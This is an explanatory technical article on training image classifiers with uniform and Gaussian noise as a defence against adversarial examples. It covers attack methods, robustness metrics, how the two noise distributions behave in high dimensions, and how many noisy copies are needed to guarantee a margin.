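# Uniform and Gaussian noise augmentation for adversarial robustness

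## What noise augmentation is and how robustness is measured

Noise augmentation is a way of training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The trainer adds small random perturbations to the training inputs but keeps their labels, so a picture of a cat with some static on it is still labelled as a cat. Researchers have used noise this way since the 1990s to help neural networks perform better on new data. Since 2017 some have also proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier get them wrong. It is not obvious that this should work, because a classifier can be almost unaffected by random changes and still be very easy to fool with chosen ones.

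A network can withstand most large random changes to an image but fail under a much smaller change chosen to mislead it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes from cats in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The network classified one cat image correctly. They then changed the image in the direction that raised the network's error fastest. After a change of total length 1.94, in which no number moved by more than 0.19, the network classified it as an aeroplane. They also tried 2,000 random changes about ten times as long, and only 83 changed the classification.

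Sutton and colleagues found that random noise no larger than their attack's perturbation rarely changed an image's predicted class. They took every aeroplane and cat image in the test set that their attack could flip to the other class, and tested each with 2,000 random perturbations no larger than the attack's. Only 0.06% of these images changed class under any of them. Across all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the highest share for any pair was 0.26%.

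*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the first work on adversarial examples in deep networks, reported the same contrast. Adversarial perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel made a small network misread every test digit from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the network's error rate only from 2% to 2.2%.

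### Distance, margin and robust accuracy

An image with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a perturbation δ is a step away from that point. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The attack on the cat had an L2 norm of 1.94 and an L-infinity norm of 0.19.

The same change to an image can seem small in one norm and large in the other. A common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 256-step colour scale, which is hard to see. If all 3,072 numbers change by that much, the L2 norm of the change is 1.74, close to the length of the attack on the cat. The symbol ε stands for the size limit on an attack, and its value means little unless the norm is also stated.

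The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's predicted class changes. The margin of a correctly classified point is its smallest distance to that surface in a given norm, and the margin of a dataset is the smallest margin among its points. Noise augmentation is meant to increase margins.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a stated attack of size ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the ideal version in terms of δ*, the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake on a given input:

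$$\rho^{\star}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,\|\delta^{\star}(x_i)\|_p>\varepsilon\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the nearest misclassified point is more than ε away from the input, and 0 otherwise. An input that the classifier gets wrong has a distance of zero, so its bracket is always 0.

For a deep network, δ* has no closed-form solution, so an attack searches for a small perturbation that works and may find one longer than δ*. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a high score can come from a strong classifier or a weak attack. Many early defences scored well only because of gradient masking, a defect in which gradient attacks fail although nearby errors exist. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), these misleading scores created the need for AutoAttack.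 AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and RobustBench, the most widely used ranking of robust models, relies on it.

The choice of attack can change which model looks better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes results for robust classifiers on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Two of its rows:

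| Model | Clean accuracy | After PGD, 100 steps | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network (Chen 2024) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 transformer (Debenedetti 2022) | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |

The residual network leads under PGD, an attack explained in the next part, but trails under AutoAttack. The gap under AutoAttack is seven images, too few to support a firm ranking. The residual network's six-point drop from PGD to AutoAttack is harder to dismiss.

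Rankings also depend on ε. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from RobustBench's reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking. They recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Most trials of noise augmentation are older than this advice and report results for one or two values of ε, often with a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

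### Attacks and adversarial training

Most attacks use the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is, and its gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input number grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one step and moves every input number by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

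$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here θ denotes the network's parameters and y the correct label. With ε = 0.007, this step made a change too small to see in an ImageNet photograph, but it changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If there are n weights of average size m, FGSM shifts the total by εmn, because every small change moves it in the same direction. Random changes mostly cancel, so for noise uniform on [-ε, ε] and weights of equal size, the typical shift is only εm√(n/3). With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the attack moves the score 96 times as far as typical noise under the same limit. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*,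 Fawzi (2015) proved more generally that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to attack by a factor proportional to √n. Deep networks are not linear, but they show the same pattern. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used uniform noise as the weakest baseline attack on a CIFAR-10 network, and it did much less damage than gradient attacks with the same limit of 8 colour steps.

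Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size α. After each step it returns the result to the allowed region S around the original input, an operation that the symbol Π denotes:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from up to 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient methods would rarely find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

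Adversarial training uses such an attack inside the training loop. At each update the trainer attacks the current network, then adjusts the network to classify the attacked inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Adversarial perturbations go out of date as the network changes, so the trainer must keep recomputing them. Random noise is appealing largely because it avoids this work and takes almost no compute to generate.

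Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients directly. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a different model and hopes that they also fool the target, which they often do. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their MNIST perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, examples made for one network fooled a second network, which had different layer sizes but was trained on the same digit images, 98% of the time. They fooled a third network, trained on entirely different digit images, 43% of the time. Networks still usually withstand transferred attacks better than white-box ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transferred ones, so researchers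 need to state which kind of attack they used when they report robustness.

### The training objective and two ways to approximate it

Noise augmentation replaces the maximum in adversarial training with an average. For M training examples and a noise distribution q, the trainer seeks parameters that minimise the expected loss around each example:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\big]$$

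The distribution q may be uniform on a cube or a Euclidean ball, or it may be Gaussian, and in high dimensions the shape affects where the noise lands. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly for a deep network. The practical substitute is an average over K random draws per example:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_{ij},y_i)$$

Much of the later dispute stems from the difference between average and maximum loss. The maximum loss in a region is never below the average, so a network with low adversarial loss also has low average loss under noise confined to that region. But low average loss does not guarantee low adversarial loss, because a network can be right on nearly every random draw, as with the cat, and still make a mistake on a nearby input. More draws give a better estimate of the average loss, but that average may give almost no weight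 to the mistake.

Researchers draw the noise in two ways. The stored-copies procedure does all the drawing before training begins:

1. For each of the M training examples, draw K noise vectors.
2. Add each vector to the example and give the result the example's label.
3. Save the M × K noisy copies, with or without the originals.
4. Train as usual, using the same copies in every pass through the data.

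*Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (Chernyak, Raj and colleagues, 2021) used this procedure, usually with ten copies of each example. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source library that offers it as a ready-made defence, with Gaussian noise.

The fresh-noise procedure draws as it goes:

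1. Take a batch of original examples.
2. Draw a new noise vector for each example and add it.
3. Compute the loss on the noisy batch with the original labels, and update the network.
4. Discard the noise and move on to the next batch.

Sutton and colleagues did this with an extra layer at the front of the network that added noise during training but not testing. They trained for 100 passes, so each image appeared with 100 different noise vectors.

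With fresh noise, the updates follow the gradient of the true expected loss on average, even with one draw at a time. Stored copies replace the expectation with a fixed sample, and a large network may fit those points closely while its outputs between them remain poorly constrained. However, the network trains on each stored copy many times, so it has more chance to learn it.

The procedures also use data differently, so a claim that one method does better "with the same data" can mean the same number of original examples, stored rows or training updates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Storing ten copies of each makes 500,000 rows, and one pass through them takes ten times as many updates as one pass through the originals. Adding fresh noise over 100 passes produces five million noisy images and stores none of them. A comparison that fixes only one of these three quantities may let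 the others vary by a factor of ten or more.

### Origins

Training with noise began as a way to stop networks from overfitting small datasets. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that, for small noise, it is approximately equivalent to adding a penalty on how sharply the network's output changes with its input. In 2000 Olivier Chapelle, Jason Weston, Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik generalised the idea as vicinal risk minimisation, which measures the average error over a small neighbourhood of each training point, called its vicinity, instead of only at the point itself. This is the noise-augmented objective above when the vicinities are Gaussian and the labels are unchanged.

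Noise augmentation did poorly in its first tests against attacks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on uniform noise as a control for adversarial training. The noise-trained network misclassified 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a similar network with no defence and 17.9% for one with adversarial training. They called zero-mean noise "very inefficient" as a defence, since a random vector does not tend to point in the direction an attack would use.

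In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed Gaussian noise as a defence in its own right, with ten noisy samples per original. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions, usually one per example, and leaves it exposed in the others, while noise covers many directions at once. Both arguments are reasonable, but an image has thousands of directions, and ten samples cover each one thinly.

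### A picture in two dimensions

A drawing can show what the scattered copies do, but it must assume a shape for the region where the classifier is wrong. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in tiny scattered pockets, which a drawing with one smooth boundary would misrepresent. Later evidence favoured larger regions. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that adding Gaussian noise to adversarial examples did little to restore the correct answer, which suggests that such examples have plenty of wrongly classified space around them. Goodfellow and colleagues also found continuous stretches of misclassified inputs along the attack direction.

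Suppose a blue training point sits at the centre of a disc of radius 1, and a straight boundary passes 0.4 to its right, so the margin is 0.4. The classifier labels everything beyond the boundary orange. If copies of the point are scattered uniformly at random over the disc and all labelled blue, about a quarter of them land beyond the boundary, where the classifier gets them wrong. Each mistake adds to the loss, and training reduces the loss by moving the boundary to the right. If the copies filled the whole disc and the classifier got every one right, the boundary would lie outside the disc and the margin would be at least 1.

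This requires training points with different labels to be far enough apart. If an orange training point is within a distance of 2 of the blue one, their discs overlap, and copies with opposite labels can fall in the same region.

A finite number of copies leaves gaps, and how close the boundary can come to the original point depends on how much it can bend. If four copies are equally spaced on the rim of the disc, a straight boundary that keeps all four on the blue side must stay at least 0.71 from the centre. With ten copies, the minimum distance is 0.95. A curved boundary can pass between two neighbouring copies and run almost up to the original point while still classifying every copy correctly. Neural networks draw curved boundaries, although training may favour fairly smooth ones, and the loss on the copies doesn't measure how the network classifies the points between them.

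Zantedeschi and colleagues drew pictures of this kind for a small network trained on two-dimensional points that formed concentric circles or interlocking half-moons, with one artificial copy added for each original point. With Gaussian copies, the network's confidence changed more gradually across the plane than with uniform or adversarial copies. This result is suggestive, but the comparison was made by eye on a problem with only two inputs.

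In the flat drawing, a quarter of the noisy copies crossed the boundary and supplied the mistakes that training needs. The drawing is misleading for inputs with 3,072 numbers, because a much smaller share of copies would cross. Sutton and colleagues proved that, for a straight boundary at a fixed distance inside a ball of noise, this share shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

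## How uniform and Gaussian noise differ in high dimensions

The number of noisy copies that cross a decision boundary depends on the length of the noise vectors and how far they extend toward the boundary. Uniform and Gaussian noise of the same nominal size can differ by a factor of 1.73 in both. When their variances match, they affect an image classifier almost identically unless it relies on very few pixels or the noise is large.

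### Sampling recipes

Let d be the number of coordinates in an input, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The four common kinds of noise have short recipes:

- Cube noise: draw each coordinate independently and uniformly from [-a, a].
- Gaussian noise: draw each coordinate independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- Sphere noise: draw a Gaussian vector, divide it by its length and multiply it by b. The result has length exactly b and a uniformly random direction.
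- Euclidean ball noise: draw a sphere-noise vector of length b and multiply it by U^(1/d), where U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The root in the last recipe is easy to leave out, but without it the draws aren't uniform. A ball's volume grows as the d-th power of its radius, so nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Multiplying by U itself would put half the draws within half the radius, a region that holds only one part in 2^3072 of the volume when d = 3,072. Another method is to draw from a cube and discard any vector longer than b, which keeps 79% of draws in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten, and practically none in 3,072.

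### How long the noise is

Each coordinate of cube noise has variance a²/3, so its standard deviation is a/√3, or about 0.58a. The squared length of the vector is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, which averages 1,024a², so the typical length is 32a. For Gaussian noise, the sum averages 3,072σ², so the typical length is about 55.4σ.

Individual vectors differ very little from these lengths, because high and low values mostly cancel in a sum of so many independent terms. About 95% of Gaussian vectors have lengths between 54.0σ and 56.8σ, and about 95% of cube vectors between 31.5a and 32.5a. Gaussian noise has its highest density at the centre, yet a draw practically never lands near there. Ball noise is even more concentrated, with 95% of draws in the outermost 0.1% of the radius, so for images it is effectively the same as sphere noise.

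Sutton and colleagues point out that cube and Gaussian noise behave much like ball noise whose radius grows with √d. They used this to match the noise in their training trial, pairing cubes of half-width 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 with balls of radius 3.2, 16 and 32, respectively.

Comparisons that give a and σ the same value use larger Gaussian noise than uniform noise. The distribution N(0, a²) has three times the variance of U(-a, a), so its vectors are typically √3 times as long. With both set to 8/255, uniform noise has a typical length of 1.00 and Gaussian noise 1.74. If one then gives better robustness, the difference in size could be the whole reason.

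To match the variances, the trainer sets a = √3σ. For σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, the settings are:

| Noise | Setting | Typical length | Typical largest change to one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | a = 0.173 | 5.54 | 0.173 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.1 | 5.54 | 0.37 |
| Sphere | b = 5.54 | 5.54 | 0.37 |
| Euclidean ball | b = 5.54 | 5.54 | 0.37 |

With matched variances, the two kinds of noise have the same L2 norm, but the Gaussian noise is more than twice as large in the L-infinity norm. About 8.3% of Gaussian coordinates, or roughly 256 of the 3,072, fall outside the uniform noise's range of [-√3σ, √3σ], so a Gaussian vector practically never fits inside the cube that contains the uniform noise.

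### Clipping to the valid range

Added noise can push pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. If the trainer clips the noisy image, values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. Each clipped value moves back towards its original value, so clipping can only shorten the noise vector.

Clipping has the greatest effect on black and white pixels. On a black pixel, it cancels every negative draw, which halves the mean squared change for any symmetric noise. On an entirely black image, the typical length of Gaussian noise falls from 55.4σ to 39.2σ, and that of cube noise from 32a to 22.6a. Clipping also brightens a black pixel on average, by 0.40σ under Gaussian noise and by 0.43σ under cube noise of the same variance.

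With σ = 0.25, Gaussian noise pushes a mid-grey pixel out of range, where it is clipped, 4.6% of the time, while cube noise with the same standard deviation has half-width 0.433 and is never clipped at such a pixel. Each coordinate of ball or sphere noise is very close to Gaussian with standard deviation b/√d, so clipping has nearly the same effect on it as on Gaussian noise. After clipping, sphere noise vectors no longer all have the same length.

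### What small noise does to the loss

For small noise, a Taylor expansion shows what the trainer is really minimising. Let ∇L be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Then

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^{\top}\nabla L(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(x)\,\delta$$

Now average over the noise. If the noise has mean zero, the gradient term vanishes, because steps up and steps down cancel. If different coordinates are uncorrelated, the off-diagonal entries of H vanish too. With variance σ² in every coordinate, what is left is

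$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta)\big]\approx L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x)$$

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate. The penalty does not depend on the shape of the noise. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) note in *Adding noise to the input of a model* that normal and uniform noise both meet the assumptions and that the result holds for any loss with enough derivatives. It also holds for ball and sphere noise, whose coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent. U(-a, a) and N(0, a²) give penalties of different strength, with coefficients a²/6 and a²/2, because their variances differ.

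Clipping pixels to [0, 1] gives the noise a non-zero mean at pixels near 0 or 1, which breaks the zero-mean assumption. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, derived the expansion for impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with pure black or white. This noise pulls pixels towards mid-grey on average, so the expansion has a gradient term as well as the curvature term. By the same reasoning, clipping should add a gradient term, with a slightly different size for noise drawn uniformly from a cube than for Gaussian noise.

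The curvature term is awkward as a penalty, because curvature can be negative. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed how to simplify it. Take a network with one output y, target t and squared error ½(y − t)². Differentiating twice gives

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H=\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2+(y-t)\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

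The first part is never negative, but the second can have either sign. Bishop observed that the best possible output for an input is the average target for that input, apart from a correction of order σ². At the minimum, then, y − t averages to zero and the second part contributes nothing at this order. The penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

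This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which favours smooth functions by penalising their squared derivatives. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) had reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. They found that noisy inputs in effect blur the target function by convolving it with the noise density, and that for many densities this is roughly a smoothing penalty.

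Bishop's result assumes small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach the average target. Rifai and colleagues were more concerned about the second part of the trace, which has no fixed sign before training reaches the minimum and could encourage sharp bends. Their experiments suggest that it did little harm. On MNIST, Gaussian noise cut a small network's test error from 1.82% to 1.33%, and an explicit penalty on the derivatives cut it to 1.31%. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, both methods cut it from 5.74% to 4.85%. These errors were measured on clean images, so they support the equivalence between the noise and the penalty but don't show that either method resists attack.

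Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss based on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Bishop's penalty for this loss divides each squared derivative by y(1 − y), where y is now the predicted probability. It is easier to interpret in terms of the score z that the network converts to a probability with the logistic function y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The penalty on one example is then

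$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\;y(1-y)\,\lVert\nabla_x z\rVert_2^2$$

The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 for a network that is 50% confident and 0.0099 for one that is 99% confident, so the penalty on the slope becomes about 25 times weaker. A network that already classifies an example confidently can shrink the penalty further by scaling up all its scores, which raises its confidence without moving the boundary. Small noise therefore encourages wider margins only weakly, whatever its distribution.

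### Where the shape enters

The third-order term vanishes for symmetric noise, and the first difference between cube and Gaussian noise appears at fourth order. It depends on the kurtosis κ, which is the average fourth power of a coordinate divided by its squared variance. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are: it is 3 for a Gaussian and 1.8 for a uniform distribution. For independent coordinates, the fourth-order term is

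$$\frac{\sigma^4}{8}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^4 L}{\partial x_i^2\,\partial x_j^2}+\frac{(\kappa-3)\,\sigma^4}{24}\sum_i\frac{\partial^4 L}{\partial x_i^4}$$

The second sum is zero for Gaussian noise and has coefficient −σ⁴/20 for cube noise. Rifai and colleagues also took the expansion to fourth order, but their formula omits the kurtosis and the terms that mix two coordinates, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds of noise.

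For a CIFAR-10 image, the first sum has 9.4 million terms and the second has 3,072. How much the second matters depends on how the loss uses its inputs. The fourth-order term is 40% smaller for cube noise than for Gaussian noise if the loss depends on a single coordinate, but only 0.013% smaller if the loss depends on an equally weighted sum of all 3,072 coordinates.

### Limits of the expansion for ReLU networks

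According to *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (2022), a noise expansion of this kind converges if the noise is small enough and the activation and loss functions are analytic, meaning that they equal their own Taylor series. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLUs are not analytic because they have a kink at zero.

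A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and its scores are exactly linear within each one. In *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) derived Bishop-style penalties for such networks and stated that the linear approximation has zero error. This is true only while the noise stays inside one region, and the regions are small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured the distance from a point to the edge of its region in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. The distance was roughly 0.4 to 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, which is 0.002 to 0.008 for 192 neurons. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, the setting that worked best for Rifai and colleagues, moves a point by about 0.1 in any given direction. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, that is 13 to 48 times the distance to the nearest edge.

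At a kink, the shape of the noise can matter at first order rather than fourth. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, used an exact formula for the average output of a ReLU layer under Gaussian noise, which needs no expansion. If a unit sits at its kink and receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, its average output is 0.399s. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation gives 0.433s, which is 8.5% more. Both averages are proportional to s, so the difference between them is too.

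This gap shrinks quickly when a unit adds up several noisy inputs. Each first-layer unit in Sutton and colleagues' networks has 27 inputs, from a 3 × 3 patch in three colours. With equal weights, the 8.5% gap falls to about 0.2%.

Some evidence suggests that the second-order penalty is a fair guide even where the mathematics does not strictly apply. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) added Gaussian noise to every layer except the output, with variances from 0.1 to 4. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the second-order term was larger than all the other terms combined throughout the first 100 training steps. Networks trained with that term in place of noise had similar test losses throughout training. But the proof assumes an infinitely differentiable loss, and the direct comparison of terms covers only early training.

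### Why a spread-out gradient hides the shape

There is a more general reason for the two kinds of noise to look alike, and it does not need the noise to be small compared with a kink. Near an image, suppose that the classifier's score is linear with weights w, so that noise changes it by

$$w^{\top}\delta=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

At matched variance, this change has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ for both kinds of noise. It is exactly normal for Gaussian noise. For cube noise it is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normal unless a few terms dominate. Because the classifier responds only to the sum, the two kinds of noise then have almost the same effect on it.

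The remaining difference depends on how many coordinates carry weight. If k coordinates have equal weights and the rest have none, the kurtosis of the sum falls short of the Gaussian value by 1.2/k. For a flat boundary at an L2 distance of 2σ or 4σ from the image, the share of noisy copies that cross is:

| Noise | Coordinates with weight | Crossing at 2σ | Crossing at 4σ, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
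| Cube | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Cube | 2 | 1.68% | 0 |
| Cube | 10 | 2.22% | 0.5 |
| Cube | 100 | 2.27% | 2.8 |
| Cube | 3,072 | 2.28% | 3.2 |
| Gaussian | any number | 2.28% | 3.2 |

Real gradients have unequal weights. The attack on the cat image followed the gradient, so it gives a rough idea of how unequal they are. No coordinate changed by more than about a tenth of the attack's total length, so none supplied more than about 1% of the squared length. Sutton and colleagues describe their attacks as typically very localised, but the kurtosis of the sum must still be at least as close to Gaussian as in the table's row for 100 coordinates. At a distance of 2σ, the two kinds of noise would differ by about one copy in 10,000.

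Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, tested this account on a deep network. They studied how much a noise distribution must be scaled up before a given share of draws changes the label. For a linear classifier with weights in a random direction, the required scale is about √d times the distance to the boundary, which is Fawzi's factor. This holds, up to constants, for uniform noise from a cube or ball and for Gaussian noise, if the distance is measured in the norm that fits the noise. They also proved similar bounds for classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the image.

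Franceschi and colleagues set the share at 1.5% in their experiments. They fitted one constant on a linear digit classifier and used it to predict the required noise for VGG-19, an ImageNet network, on 200 photographs. The predictions were accurate for every norm they tried. Cube noise also resembles the error from rounding pixel values, so the same formula predicts how coarsely one can round an image before its label changes. It gave a good approximation on 8,000 photographs, most of which kept their label under heavy rounding, for example to 3 bits. These experiments tested networks that were already trained, so they don't show that training on uniform noise would produce the same network as training on Gaussian noise.

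A nonlinear network could in principle tell uniform and Gaussian noise apart. For example, it could count the coordinates that differ sharply from their neighbours and so detect the few hundred large changes that only Gaussian noise makes. Training does little to encourage such a detector because the labels stay the same under noise, but the central-limit argument does not rule it out.

### When the shape can matter

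The shape of the noise is easy to see with only one or two inputs. In the table, matched cube noise on a single coordinate never crosses a boundary at 2σ, while Gaussian noise crosses it 2.28% of the time. Zantedeschi and colleagues saw confidence fall more gradually with Gaussian copies, but their networks also had only one or two inputs, so the result may not carry over to images.

A classifier with thousands of inputs can depend on only one of them, as in Franceschi and colleagues' example with weights (1, 0, …, 0). Cube noise then cannot change the label until its half-width exceeds the distance to the boundary, and the factor of √d disappears. A real network that relies on a small patch or a few bright pixels could show a milder version of this effect. When Franceschi and colleagues confined Gaussian noise to the nearly white pixels of ImageNet photographs, their prediction mostly held,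 but images with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more noise than predicted. They suggested this was because white pixels often belong to the background, so the boundary's direction is not random with respect to them.

Large noise weakens the argument in several ways. Clipping affects the two distributions differently, and how often noise crosses a boundary many standard deviations away depends on the tails. At 4σ, cube noise on ten coordinates crosses about a sixth as often as Gaussian noise. The assumption of a flat boundary can also fail. Of 2,000 random changes to the cat image, each about ten times as long as the attack, 83 crossed the boundary. These changes had a standard deviation of about 0.35 in any given direction, so a flat boundary at the attack's length of 1.94 would be 5.5 standard deviations away, and only about one draw in 66 million would cross it. Either the boundary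 curves around the image or part of it lies closer than the attack found, and in both cases a linear approximation along the gradient poorly predicts the effect of noise that large.

The second-order penalty is identical for any zero-mean, uncorrelated noise of the same variance, so any regularisation advantage of Gaussian noise at equal variance must come from higher-order effects. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) argues that Gaussian noise added to a network's internal activations should regularise most strongly because it is the worst case in an information-theoretic game. However, the noise that destroys the most information about a signal does not necessarily move a decision boundary the furthest.

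Recent comparisons in related settings found only small differences between noise types. In *The relative importance of being Gaussian* (2025), a network learned to recover a single number by removing noise step by step, as image generators do. Over 100 trials with matched variances, the error was 0.0548 for Gaussian noise and 0.0534 for uniform noise. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) reports that when a network's weights receive Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, training with Laplace noise gives only marginally better results than training with Gaussian noise. Neither experiment added noise to images and then attacked the classifier, so they are weak evidence about adversarial robustness. Certified guarantees need separate treatment because their proofs use the exact shape of the noise distribution.

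## Theory: how many noisy copies a guaranteed margin needs

In the two-dimensional picture, ten evenly spaced copies were enough to keep a straight boundary away from a point. In 3,072 dimensions, ten copies of an image guarantee no margin, because a flat boundary can pass through the image and still have all ten copies on one side. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) worked out how many copies are enough to guarantee a margin in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*. For CIFAR-10, tens of thousands of copies per image are enough, but they guarantee only a small part of the best possible margin.

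### The worst separator that fits the data

Take a dataset S with two classes that some flat boundary can separate, and let γ* be the largest L2 margin that any flat boundary achieves on it. The trainer adds a set S′ of artificial points and accepts any linear classifier that gets every point right. Rajput and colleagues ask how bad the result can be. Their worst-case margin is

$$\alpha(S,S')=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}(S\cup S')}\gamma_h(S)$$

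Here H(S ∪ S′) is the set of linear separators of the combined data, and γ_h(S) is the margin of separator h on the original points only. A point exactly on the boundary counts as correctly classified. If no linear separator exists, α is −∞.

Without added points, α is zero, because one can slide any separator sideways until it touches a data point. Added points can raise α to at most γ*, because any separator of the combined data also separates the original data.

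A positive α requires at least d + 1 added points, wherever the trainer puts them. With fewer, one can always tilt and shift the boundary until it touches an original point while keeping every added point on its correct side. For CIFAR-10 images, d + 1 is 3,073. This number can also be enough. If the trainer puts d points on the maximum-margin boundary and labels them positive, then puts one more in the middle of them and labels it negative, the only separator left is the maximum-margin boundary itself. But the trainer would have to know that boundary already to place the points this way.

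Noisy copies have to stay near their original points, which can greatly increase the number needed. Rajput and colleagues construct a dataset whose positive points sit far apart along a parabola, with the negative points well below it. The tangent at any positive point separates the classes and passes more than r away from the other positive points. If the trainer adds copies within distance r of every positive point except one, the tangent at the remaining point still separates all the data, but with zero margin. In the worst case, then, each original point needs at least one copy, though other datasets may need fewer.

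### Longer noise or more copies

Rajput and colleagues then study sphere noise of radius r, which Gaussian and Euclidean ball noise closely resemble at this dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\alpha(S,S')\le r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|S'|+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

A random step of length r in d dimensions moves a point only about r/√d in any one direction. A boundary that starts at the maximum-margin position can move towards the nearest original points until it meets a noisy copy, and even the most extreme of |S′| copies reaches only about r√(2 ln|S′|/d) towards the boundary.

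With 500,000 noisy rows, d = 3,072 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.11r. It grows very slowly with the number of rows, and a worst-case margin of r/2 would take more than 10^164 rows. The number of copies must therefore grow exponentially with the dimension if the noise is only as long as the margin the trainer wants.

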